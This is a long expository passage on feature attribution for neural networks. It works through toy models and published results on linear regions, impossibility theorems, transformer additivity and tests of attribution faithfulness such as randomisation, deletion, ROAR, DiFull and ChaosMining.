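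An additive model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. Our function is additive even though x₁² is nonlinear, so with a baseline of zero its score divides into 9 and 1 without any further rule. LIME explicitly fits an additive surrogate, which is an additive model that stands in for the network. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that methods such as SHAP and LRP also imply one if we expect removing a feature with an attribution of 2 to lower the score by 2.

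Linearity is also an axiom about attribution methods, one of the four that together uniquely determine the Shapley value. It requires the attributions for the sum of two models to equal the sum of their separate attributions. Integrated Gradients satisfies this for any two networks, however nonlinear, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Grad-CAM doesn't, because of its final ReLU. Suppose two classifiers share the same feature maps, and at some position the weighted sum of those maps is 1 for one classifier and −1 for the other. Their Grad-CAM maps have values of 1 and 0 there, which add up to 1, but the Grad-CAM map for their combined score has a value of 0.

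We can sometimes rewrite a nonlinear calculation in an exact linear form by freezing part of it. In x₁² + x₂, for example, we can write x₁² as x₁·x₁ and hold one factor at its current value of 3. This gives 3x₁ + x₂, which equals the correct score of 10 at (3, 1). Relevance propagation does something similar when it treats the divisor in a normalisation layer as a constant, and some recurrent networks allow the same rewriting across time steps. The frozen form reproduces the score at the current input but doesn't correctly predict how the score changes. If x₁ rises to 3.1, it gives 10.3 instead of 10.61, because its coefficient of 3 is half the true gradient of 6.

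### ReLU networks are exactly linear near almost every input

For a ReLU network, the frozen form and the first-order approximation are the same. Each ReLU works like a switch that is either on or off. Once we know which switches are on, every layer is a linear calculation, and the whole network reduces to

f(x) = W·x + b,

where W is the gradient. A small enough change to the image flips no switches, so the formula also holds exactly for nearby images. The exceptions are images that put some unit exactly on the border between on and off.

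Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, show that the images sharing one set of switch positions form a convex region, and they calculate how far an image is from the region's edge. If zⱼ is the value that reaches switch j and ∇zⱼ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, the distance is

minⱼ |zⱼ| / ‖∇zⱼ‖.

The dog detector, 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), changes slope only at the line x₁ + x₂ = 1. An input's distance from this line is |1 − x₁ − x₂| divided by √2, the length of the gradient of 1 − x₁ − x₂. That distance is |−1|/√2 ≈ 0.71 at (1, 1), but only |−0.1|/√2 ≈ 0.07 at (0.6, 0.5).

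A large ReLU network has many units that switch on or off, and a linear description of the network holds exactly only up to the nearest boundary where one of them switches. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) notes that one can construct networks whose number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth. Such counts may exaggerate the problem for ordinary networks. In an example from *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), adding slight noise to the weights and biases greatly simplified a network's regions. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) therefore measure how densely the regions are packed around the data, and prove that this density limits how much the network's output varies there.

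Small linear regions would not be a problem if neighbouring ones had nearly the same gradient. But suppose a score zigzags upwards as one pixel brightens, with its slope switching between 3 and −1 every 0.005 of brightness. Over longer distances the score rises at an average rate of 1, but the gradient is always 3 or −1. In most places it exactly predicts the effect of changing the pixel by 0.001, but it never correctly predicts the effect of a 0.1 change. SmoothGrad would recover the average slope, which explains why it can help even though the original gradient contains no error.

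Lee and colleagues propose training the network to have wider linear regions around its training images. This makes the gradient more stable, but a stable gradient can still be large, so the network may remain vulnerable to adversarial images. Like training with masks, this method requires training a new network, so it doesn't explain one that is already trained.

The exact linear form may also leave surprisingly little for the pixels to explain. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Instance-wise Linearization of Neural Network for Model Interpretation*, computed W·x and b separately for several convolutional networks and checked how well each part classified images by itself:

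| Network and images | Full network | W·x alone | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, handwritten digits | 99.2% | 99.3% | 16.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 37.8% | 85.7% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.7% | 5.6% | 58.9% |

The term b varies with the image. It combines the network's internal offsets, which in these larger networks come mainly from batch normalisation, after they have passed through the switches that are on for that image. The term b therefore contains a lot of information about the image, but no pixel gets credit for it. The same happens in the dog detector at (1, 1), where W is (0, 0) and b is 1, so neither input gets credit for the output.

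For these networks, gradient times input consists of exactly the terms of W·x. On ResNet50, W·x alone classifies only one ImageNet photograph in eighteen correctly, so it is hard to regard it as a full account of the output. The table measures accuracy, however, so we can't use it to work out what fraction of each logit comes from b. Li and colleagues suggest training without batch normalisation, which would remove most of b.

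### A product of two features

The product f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ is the simplest model with an interaction. It is like a bicycle detector that responds only when both a wheel and a handlebar are present.

If the score is the product x₁x₂, then at (1, 1) the score is 1 and the gradient is (x₂, x₁) = (1, 1). Gradient times input gives each feature 1, for a total of 2. Each derivative holds the other feature fixed, so both features get credit for the whole product. With three factors, the total would be three times the score.

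Noise divides the output in a different way. If we add independent noise e₁ and e₂, each with variance s², the score becomes

(1 + e₁)(1 + e₂) = 1 + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂,

and its variance is 2s² + s⁴. Each feature produces s² by itself. The s⁴ appears only when both features vary, so it belongs to neither. At a noise level of 0.1 it makes up about 0.5% of the variance, and the model looks additive. At a noise level of 1 it makes up a third.

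Around (0, 0), the interaction is all there is. The score is e₁e₂, and reverse correlation, which multiplies each feature's noise by the score and averages, gives

E[e₁ · e₁e₂] = E[e₁²] · E[e₂] = s² · 0 = 0

for the wheel and zero for the handlebar as well. The gradient at (0, 0) is also zero, and noise in one feature at a time never changes the score. We can find the effect by correlating the score with the product of the two noises, since E[e₁e₂ · e₁e₂] = s⁴. But this requires testing pairs, and a 28 by 28 image has 306,936 pairs of pixels.

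Integrated Gradients and Shapley values avoid the double counting at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), both give ½ each to the wheel and handlebar, to the ears and tail of the dog detector, and to the two features of the average (x₁ + x₂)/2. If we remove one feature, however, the product falls to 0, the average falls to ½ and the dog detector stays at 1. The attributions are complete in all three cases, but they are also identical, so we can't use them to predict the effect of removing a feature.

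### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, turned this kind of ambiguity into a general result. They proved that any method that is both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some ordinary questions about a model. One feature is enough to see why. Take

f(x) = x and g(x) = min(3x, 2 − x),

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. But f rises steadily, while g rises to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls, so at the input f is rising and g is falling. Completeness forces the single feature's attribution to be 1 in both cases. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages slopes of 3 and −1 for g and gets 1.

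Suppose someone uses the attribution to predict whether a slightly larger x would raise the score. The attribution is the same for f and g, so any rule based on it alone predicts a rise with the same probability p for both models. The prediction is right with probability p for f and 1 − p for g, so its average accuracy across the two models is 1/2, the same as a coin flip.

The theorem states this for whole classes of models. It fixes an input, a feature and a neighbourhood of the input, and considers two competing claims about how the model behaves as the feature changes within that neighbourhood. Sensitivity is the lowest probability of correctly recognising a model for which one claim holds, and specificity is the same for the other claim. For any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

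sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Completeness here means that the attributions sum to the difference between the score and its average over a distribution of baselines, which may be a single image. The linearity condition is weaker than the usual axiom because it applies only to additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions. It requires each feature to get the same attribution that its function would give it alone. We can therefore make f or g one term of an additive model with many features and reach the same conclusion about its feature.

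The argument also assumes that the baselines lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood, so that a model can change its behaviour there and bring its total back to the required value. The class of models must include functions that can do this. Piecewise linear functions such as g are enough, and neural networks easily meet the condition.

Integrated Gradients meets both of the requirements here, so Sarpong and Commey's summary of the result, that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, isn't quite right. But meeting them doesn't settle the question a user wants to answer. The plain gradient isn't complete, but it is 1 for f and −1 for g, so it separates the two models. It can answer questions about very small changes, though it gives no guarantee about larger ones.

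The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show whether trained networks behave like g. When they do, switching to another method with the same properties probably won't help much. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

Knowing something about the model beforehand would help. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with all the functions that give the observed output at the input, then keep only those that also give the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels. Learning the gradient rules out many differentiable functions, but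 the remaining ones can still curve as sharply as before, so the set is no less complex. SHAP is similarly uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth.

Gradients become informative if the function has small gradients and little curvature, and SHAP becomes informative if the model uses shallow trees. Limiting curvature helps because it bounds the error of the first-order approximation. If the slope in any direction changes by at most K per unit of distance, the error at distance r is at most ½Kr², so with K = 0.1 it is at most 0.05 at distance 1. Without such a limit, the same gradient is compatible with almost any score at that distance.

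Günther and colleagues also suggest that developers could attest that an explanation holds throughout a stated neighbourhood, not just at one input. Their theory deals with tabular data, and they leave its consequences for images to later work. For vision, the neighbourhood would have to include changes people care about, such as a shift in lighting, which may alter thousands of pixels at once.

### Robust attributions and useful advice

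Some users want to learn from an attribution how to get a different decision, which researchers call recourse. They might also expect the attribution to be robust, meaning that a tiny change to the input should not completely change the advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some continuous models no attribution method can provide both recourse and robustness, whether or not the method is complete.

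In this definition, a user can move the input by at most a distance δ and wants to gain at least τ. Whenever a move within δ can achieve this gain, the attribution must point towards an input that does so. The attribution's length doesn't matter, and if several directions work, it can point in any of them. Robustness requires only that the attribution change continuously with the input.

In one example, f(x) = x² and the user wants a higher score. If the user can change x by at most δ = 2 and needs the score to rise by at least τ = 1, moving right works for any x of −0.75 or more, and moving left works for any x of 0.75 or less. The attribution therefore has to be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it indicates no direction even though moving either way would work. SmoothGrad gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0.

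Fokkema and colleagues also tested a model that checks profile pictures. It squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and rejects the picture if the result is too low. If the two averages are equal, making the background either darker or lighter would raise the result, but the gradient is zero. For one such picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel zero, SHAP gave every pixel a barely visible negative value, and LIME, with the person and background marked by hand, gave every pixel the same large positive value. None of these maps shows that the user should change the brightness of one part relative to the other.

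The conflict disappears if the accepted inputs form a convex set, because each rejected input then has a single nearest accepted input, which changes continuously with the rejected one. Linear classifiers have this property, but very few useful vision models are likely to. The profile checker lacks it because its accepted pictures form two separate groups, one with dark backgrounds and one with light backgrounds.

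In the same work, Fokkema and colleagues suggest two less restrictive solutions. The explanation could list every direction that works instead of choosing one, so it would not have to jump from "darker" to "lighter". Or it could use more abstract features in which the model is linear. For the profile checker, contrast would be such a feature, and the advice would be to increase it. Where neither solution is possible, they would give up robustness rather than recourse, because advice that doesn't work is useless to the person who asked for it.

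### Transformers and additive models

Leemann and colleagues found a more specific mismatch between attributions and transformers. An additive model adds up a weight for each token, so each extra copy of a token with weight 1.5 raises the output by 1.5. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, a transformer can't do this.

The reason is that attention takes averages. Suppose the input consists of n copies of the same token. Each copy has the same value vector v, and the attention weights aⱼ sum to one, so the layer collects

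Σⱼ aⱼv = v

whatever the value of n. The later parts of the network receive the same vector for one copy as for ten, so they must give the same output. The argument carries over to any number of layers. It leaves only trivial exceptions, in which the output is constant or depends entirely on the first token.

To test this, Leemann and colleagues built a dataset in which each word added a fixed amount to the correct score, and trained the language models BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on it. They then gave the models the word "perfect", worth 1.5, repeated different numbers of times. The outputs stayed almost constant when they should have risen with each repetition. SHAP overestimated the word's contribution in short sequences and underestimated it in long ones, because it divided a nearly constant output among more words as the sequence grew. For an ordinary ReLU network trained on the same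 data, SHAP's estimates were close to 1.5 at every length.

The proof may not carry over to images, and Leemann and colleagues tested no vision transformers. It leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position, although the language models in the experiment had them. It also compares inputs of different lengths, whereas a vision transformer usually receives a fixed number of patches. That number does vary when an attribution method removes hidden patches from the input. Even then, a class token that is always present weakens the argument, because its share of the attention shrinks as patches are added, and the network can use that share to infer how many there are.

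They propose replacing the single attribution with two numbers per token, a value v and an importance s. Their surrogate, SLALOM, gives the output

F = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

Suppose one token has a value of 2 and another has a value of −1 but three times the weight. Alone, they output 2 and −1. Together they output ¼·2 + ¾·(−1) = −0.25, whereas an additive model would predict 1.

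When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten words from a text, a version of SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, a form of LRP. But when they tested the rankings by inserting or removing words in order of attribution, SLALOM and SHAP did about equally well on average. SLALOM's two numbers per token therefore seem more useful for predicting the size of an effect than for finding the most influential parts. SLALOM still doesn't represent the meaning of particular combinations, such as the words in a phrase or, presumably, a wheel next to a handlebar.

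### Fixing the question and querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know before choosing a method, and then testing for that directly. For the models f and g, we can raise the input from 1 to 1.1 and run each model again. The score rises to 1.1 for f and falls to 0.9 for g, which we could not tell from the attribution.

Checking whether the model behaves as expected for every change within a neighbourhood takes more runs, because it might fail in only part of that neighbourhood. If it fails in 1% of the neighbourhood, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. At a thousand images per second, 20,000 tests would take 20 seconds, which is slow for a heat map but acceptable for investigating a serious fault. Someone still has to choose realistic changes to test, so this approach shares the problem of unnatural images that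 affects all the hiding methods.

Even when the model is completely linear, whether an attribution is right depends on the question we ask. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes suppressor variables, which have no statistical connection to the correct answer but help a model cancel out a disturbance. Suppose the brightness of an object indicates its class, but the lighting varies between photographs. A good model could correct for this by subtracting the brightness of a blank wall in the background. The wall gets a large negative weight, and gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all attribute importance to it. This is right if we want to know what the model uses, but misleading if we want to know which parts of the photograph are related to the class.

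### Reporting interactions

We can also report the interactions themselves, instead of dividing them among single features. With two features, let v(S) again be the score when only the features in S are present. Each feature's own effect is v({i}) − v(∅), and the interaction is whatever remains:

I₁₂ = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅).

This separates the three models to which Integrated Gradients and Shapley values gave the same attributions at (1, 1):

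| Model | Effect of x₁ alone | Effect of x₂ alone | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Product, x₁·x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog detector, min(x₁ + x₂, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

A positive interaction means that the two features have a greater effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that they are at least partly redundant. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally between the two features, so all three models get ½ and ½. Leemann and colleagues mention an extension, n-Shapley values, which reports interactions among groups of up to n features.

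The difficulty is the number of groups. A 7 by 7 grid of patches has 49 single attributions, 1,176 pairs and 18,424 groups of three. A vision transformer with a 14 by 14 grid has 19,110 pairs, far too many to draw over a photograph. In practice, someone has to choose a few larger regions first, and the results then leave out any interaction between patches in the same region.

Interactions depend on the baseline, just as single attributions do. Changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) reduces the product's interaction from 1 to 0 and gives the handlebar all the credit, even though the model still multiplies its two inputs.

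## How can an attribution be tested?

The dog and bicycle detectors are small enough that we can work out by hand what each cue does. But a trained vision network has millions of weights, and nobody knows the correct attribution for any photograph it classifies. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, using facts they can be sure of. For example, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heat maps should differ from those of a trained network.

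### Randomising the network

Some heat maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network. A map that neatly traces a bird may therefore contain no information about the network that classified the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison and proposed two tests to catch such maps.

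One test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until the whole network is random. At each stage, it recomputes the heat map and compares it with the original. The other shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If training on scans with randomly shuffled diagnoses leaves the heat maps unchanged, the maps can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

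Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, stayed almost the same however much of the network was random, so both methods failed.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after many layers had been randomised. They compared maps by rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels rank in the same order in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation stayed high if they ignored the signs of the attributions, but if they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

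For example, in an image of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are 0, so gradient times input gives them zero attribution whatever the weights are. Suppose two pixels in the stroke have the value 1, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.3 in the trained network and −0.4 and 0.6 in the one with random weights. The attributions for each pixel have opposite signs in the two networks, but a map of their absolute values shows a bright digit on a black background in both cases, because it mostly reproduces the input image.

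### The dispute over randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that these tests can't rank attribution methods, partly because random noise passes them easily. A common measure of similarity between two maps A and B, called SSIM, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the maps within a small window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical maps. For unrelated maps the covariance is zero, so with variances of 0.04 and C = 0.0009 the factor is only 0.011. A method that ignored the network and printed new random numbers each time would therefore get nearly the best possible result. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they pass.

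Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when layers are randomised. Write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the early layers and g the later ones. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it, so the pixel should get zero credit before and after g is randomised. When they randomised only the later layers of the convolutional network VGG-16, layer-wise relevance propagation still highlighted a fish's outline but not grass or the surface of a lake. In ResNet-34, some connections carry signals past each layer, and randomising a single layer left the logits for 1,000 classes strongly correlated with their old values, so the heat map should also stay similar.

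We can't defend guided backpropagation with these arguments, because its maps changed little even when every layer, including the early ones, was random. But when Binder and colleagues covered regions with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation predicted the effect on the output much better than plain gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation may have done well because it marks strong edges, and most trained networks need the edges of the object.

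The results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave a clearly different map for a random network, so it passed. If a photograph contains only one object, the maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight.

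If a map stays the same after the model is completely randomised, that is a serious warning. Passing the test is only weak evidence for a map, because maps made of noise would change just as much. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomising its model changed the maps and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports.

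### Weaknesses of deletion and insertion tests

Deletion and insertion tests change the image and leave the trained network as it is. Each test can detect some flaws in an attribution that the other misses. Suppose a photograph contains the two cues for one of our detectors and some irrelevant grass. A good attribution should rank the grass last. The table gives the average score over the three steps of each test.

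| Detector | Order of attribution | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | ears, tail, grass | 0.33 | 1 |
| Dog | ears, grass, tail | 0.67 | 1 |
| Bicycle | wheel, handlebar, grass | 0 | 0.67 |
| Bicycle | wheel, grass, handlebar | 0 | 0.33 |

Insertion misses the mistake about the dog because the ears alone already bring the score to 1, and deletion misses the one about the bicycle because removing the wheel already brings the score to 0.

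Both tests use only the order of the attributions, so values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 get the same result as 100, 2 and 1. A method could therefore get a perfect result even if its values can't be read as shares of the model's score.

Schinagl and colleagues, who trained their explainer AHA on the deletion and insertion tests, also report a measure that depends on the size of the heat map's values. They rescale the heat map to values between 0 and 1, multiply the image by it, and record the average percentage drop in the class score. On a vision transformer, MDA, which searches for the best order of patches for each image, ranked fourth of ten methods on deletion and tied for third on insertion. It ranked ninth on average drop, at 48.7%, compared with 22.9% for Integrated Gradients. ViT-CX, a method based on hiding patches, ranked eighth on deletion but third on average drop.

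The average drop is also flawed. A map with values close to 1 everywhere leaves the image almost intact, so the model's confidence barely drops, even though the map doesn't distinguish any part of the image from the rest.

Deletion and insertion results also depend on the filler that replaces removed pixels. Schinagl and colleagues average over black, grey and blurred fillers, which makes their results less arbitrary, but they still list this sensitivity as a known shortcoming.

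### Removing pixels and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with the unnatural look of half-erased images. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest attributions from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network was trained on images with gaps, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels contained information missing from the rest of the image. Removing the same number of random pixels provides a baseline.

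ROAR tests a different network from the one the attribution explained. Suppose ears and tails always appear together in a set of photographs, and the original detector uses only the ears. A correct attribution ranks the ears first. If we remove the ears from every photograph and retrain, the new network can learn to use the tails and be just as accurate, so the correct attribution would fail the test, and one that wrongly included the tails would do better.

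ROAR can also underestimate the importance of the removed pixels. If the removed region has the outline of a dog, the new network may learn to recognise the shape of the hole, and its accuracy will stay high even though the pixels inside mattered. ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Comparing eight methods at five levels of removal requires 40 training runs, and more if each is repeated to account for chance.

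ROAR is best suited to testing which pixels contain information about the class that the rest of the image lacks. This is useful for studying a dataset, but it doesn't identify what a particular network relies on.

### DiFull: making part of the answer certain

Another approach is to build a network in which some attributions are known to be wrong. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, started from an existing test, the grid pointing game. It arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid and asks for an attribution of one class's logit. The result is

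L = (positive attribution inside the correct cell) / (positive attribution in the whole grid).

An even map gets 0.25, and a map with all its positive credit in the correct cell gets 1.

This game's weakness is that the network can use the whole grid. If the top-left and bottom-right cells contain two breeds of dog, the fur in the bottom-right cell may raise the logit for the breed in the top-left cell. Credit in the bottom-right cell would then be faithful, but the game counts it as a mistake.

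DiFull disconnects the cells by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each cell its own classification head, the final stage that turns feature maps into class scores. This is equivalent to setting a filter's weights to zero wherever it would overlap a neighbouring photograph. The head for the top-left cell receives no input from the other three, so changing their pixels has no effect on its scores. If an attribution method gives those pixels any credit for the top-left scores, it is certainly wrong, whatever baseline or path it uses.

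Rao and colleagues also put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells. A method that highlights anything that looks like the class will highlight both photographs, although only one can influence the score.

Eleven attribution methods were tested on the convolutional networks VGG11 and ResNet18, using photographs that the networks had classified with at least 99% confidence. Each method produced 2,000 attributions for each version of the test.

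Gradient methods did almost perfectly on DiFull because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero by construction. Guided backpropagation passed too, despite failing the randomisation test. In the ordinary grid, where the cells are connected, gradient methods produced noisy pixel maps, with positive credit nearly as likely to fall outside the correct cell as inside it.

Grad-CAM, in contrast, gave credit to both photographs of the repeated class. Suppose a feature map for fur has the value 4 in the two dog cells and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient is 1 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid to get 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by it. Both dog cells get 1, so half the credit is certainly wrong and L is 0.5. Multiplying each position by its own gradient would give 4 and 0, and L would be 1. Layer-CAM, a variant that does this,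 did not credit both photographs.

Occlusion did well because hiding a disconnected cell doesn't change the score. RISE, which uses random masks, did poorly because a pixel in a disconnected cell gets credit whenever it happens to be visible together with useful pixels. Some of RISE's poor result may be due to the measure, since RISE gives positive values even to irrelevant pixels, such as the grass in the dog detector's photograph, and L counts all of these as credit.

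The same study found that comparisons between methods are often unfair because the methods explain different amounts of the network. Grad-CAM usually explains only what comes after the last convolutional layer, whereas Integrated Gradients usually explains the whole network, back to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues applied both at the last convolutional layer, the two methods located the correct cell about equally well in the ordinary grid.

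Smoothing helped close the gap at the pixel level. On VGG11, with a grid 448 pixels wide, Integrated Gradients maps smoothed over a 257-pixel window located the cell better than Grad-CAM did at its usual layer. Smoothing also improved gradient times input on VGG11, but not on ResNet18 or on a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation centres values around zero, which scrambles the signs of the contributions and moves the useful information into the network's offsets. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that these offsets alone can classify most images.

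DiFull can prove an attribution wrong but not right, because a map that highlights only the grass in the correct cell gets the same perfect result as one that highlights the dog. The separate heads are also artificial, although results were very similar in DiPart, a version in which the heads can receive some information from across cell borders.

### ChaosMining: planting the useful feature

*ChaosMining* (Shi, Kan and colleagues, 2024) builds the ground truth into the data instead of the network. Each image is 224 by 224 pixels and contains one 32-by-32-pixel photograph from CIFAR-10. The rest is either random noise or a picture of flowers. Only the CIFAR-10 photograph determines the correct label, and it is always in the centre in some versions of the test and randomly placed in others.

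Shi and colleagues trained eight networks on these images. For each attribution, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the planted photograph contains, drew the smallest rectangle around them, and measured its overlap with the photograph, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives results for a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

| Network | Background and position | Accuracy | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Hiding patches |
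|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | noise, centre | 83.2% | 0.656 | 0.457 | 0.682 |
| ResNet50 | flowers, centre | 87.7% | 0.762 | 0.680 | 0.863 |
| ResNet50 | flowers, random | 85.1% | 0.675 | 0.613 | 0.417 |
| ViT-B/16 | noise, centre | 48.1% | 0.085 | 0.117 | 0.369 |
| ViT-B/16 | flowers, centre | 52.5% | 0.671 | 0.485 | 0.752 |
| ViT-B/16 | flowers, random | 22.6% | 0.178 | 0.085 | 0.097 |

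Shi and colleagues' results are less clear than their conclusion that the plain gradient almost always did best. With the photograph in the centre, hiding patches beat the gradient in nine of the twelve cases in which the network had learned the task. The gradient's advantage came mainly from images with random positions.

The accuracy column is needed to interpret the overlaps. Two other networks, AlexNet and VGG13, got only 10% of the labels right, which is chance for ten classes, and their overlaps were about 0.02 or lower. These overlaps were low because the networks had not learned to use the photograph, not because the attribution methods failed. ViT-B/16, however, got 48.1% of the labels right with a noise background, which is possible only if it used the planted photograph. The gradient's overlap of 0.085 therefore reflects a failure of the attribution or of the way the overlap was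 measured.

The rectangle makes the measure very sensitive to stray pixels. Suppose 1,023 of the 1,024 top-ranked pixels lie on a photograph in the centre, and the last is in the top-left corner of the image. The rectangle then grows to 128 by 128 pixels, and the overlap falls to 0.06. A faithful attribution will also get a low result if the network uses only a small part of the photograph, such as the funnel of a ship.

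### Criteria that reverse each other's rankings

So far guided backpropagation has failed one test and passed others, and the plain gradient has done well at finding planted photographs but poorly in ordinary grids. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that we should expect this. They rewrite eight published criteria in a common form, which specifies which altered inputs to compare, what counts as a good result for each, and how to combine the results. The criteria fall into three groups:

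- Some ask whether the attributions predict how the score changes. Infidelity, for example, is the average squared error of that prediction.
- Others, including deletion, ask whether the score falls when the top-ranked features are disturbed. For a single selected set of features, this is called comprehensiveness.
- The rest, including insertion, ask whether the top-ranked features are enough to keep the score high. For a selected set, this is called sufficiency.

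Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can reverse one another's rankings of explanations. For example, a dog detector might compute its score as 0.6 · min(ears + tail, 1) + 0.4 · fur. If all three cues are clearly visible, the score is 1. One explanation selects the ears and another selects the fur.

| Selected feature | Score with only this feature | Score without it |
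|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.6 | 1 |
| Fur | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The ears rank higher on sufficiency because the score stays higher when only the ears are kept than when only the fur is. The fur ranks higher on comprehensiveness, since removing it lowers the score by 0.4 while removing the ears changes nothing. Both measurements are exact, so more careful measurement won't resolve the disagreement.

Infidelity can conflict with the other two criteria because it depends on the size of the attributions. For the linear model 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), the correct attribution is (2, 1). The attribution (4, 2) ranks the features correctly but is twice too large, while (1.4, 1.6) ranks them incorrectly but is closer to the correct values. If we remove one feature at a time, the average squared error is 2.5 for the first and 0.36 for the second, so the second has the better infidelity score. The first scores better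 on the other two criteria if we select its top feature.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring an attribution to be "faithful" is incomplete without stating what the attribution is meant to show. Their main example is a notice giving a loan applicant the principal reasons for a refusal. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either part of the joint effect would lower the risk score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. The notice would therefore give an applicant no reason to check the record of their credit use, even if it contained a mistake.

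The purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice of criterion without fully settling it. The purpose of a loan notice gives good grounds for using an applicant close to the approval threshold as the baseline, but leaves open how to rank factors that interact. Similarly, an engineer with a vision model needs a deletion test to check whether a detector would fail without the road markings, or an insertion test to check whether the markings alone can trigger it.

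### Scores that depend on the class

A single average can also hide large differences between classes. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found such differences in classifiers of time series, such as sensor recordings. They used the degradation score, as Schulz and colleagues did for images, and averaged the gap between the score's two removal curves. A larger gap suggests a better attribution.

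On the FordB dataset, the three best attribution methods had clearly positive gaps for one class and gaps close to zero for the other. Baer and colleagues suggest that the classifier associates the filler with one of the classes. If it treats a flat line as a sign of class 0, replacing parts of a class 0 recording with a flat line won't change its prediction, however accurate the attribution is. An image classifier that labels dark pictures "piano" would cause the same problem if the filler were black.

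To reveal such differences, they subtract a penalty from the average gap. For two classes with average gaps a and b, the penalty is half the difference between them. If the classes are equally large, the result is

(a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2,

which is simply the smaller of a and b. For occlusion on the FordA dataset with one classifier, the penalty reduced the result from 0.198 to 0.000. The gap must therefore have been about 0.396 for one class and zero for the other. A test set with 90% of its examples from the first class would give an average of 0.36, and one with 10% would give 0.04, for exactly the same attributions. On a dataset with seven classes the drop was much smaller, from 0.290 to 0.229.

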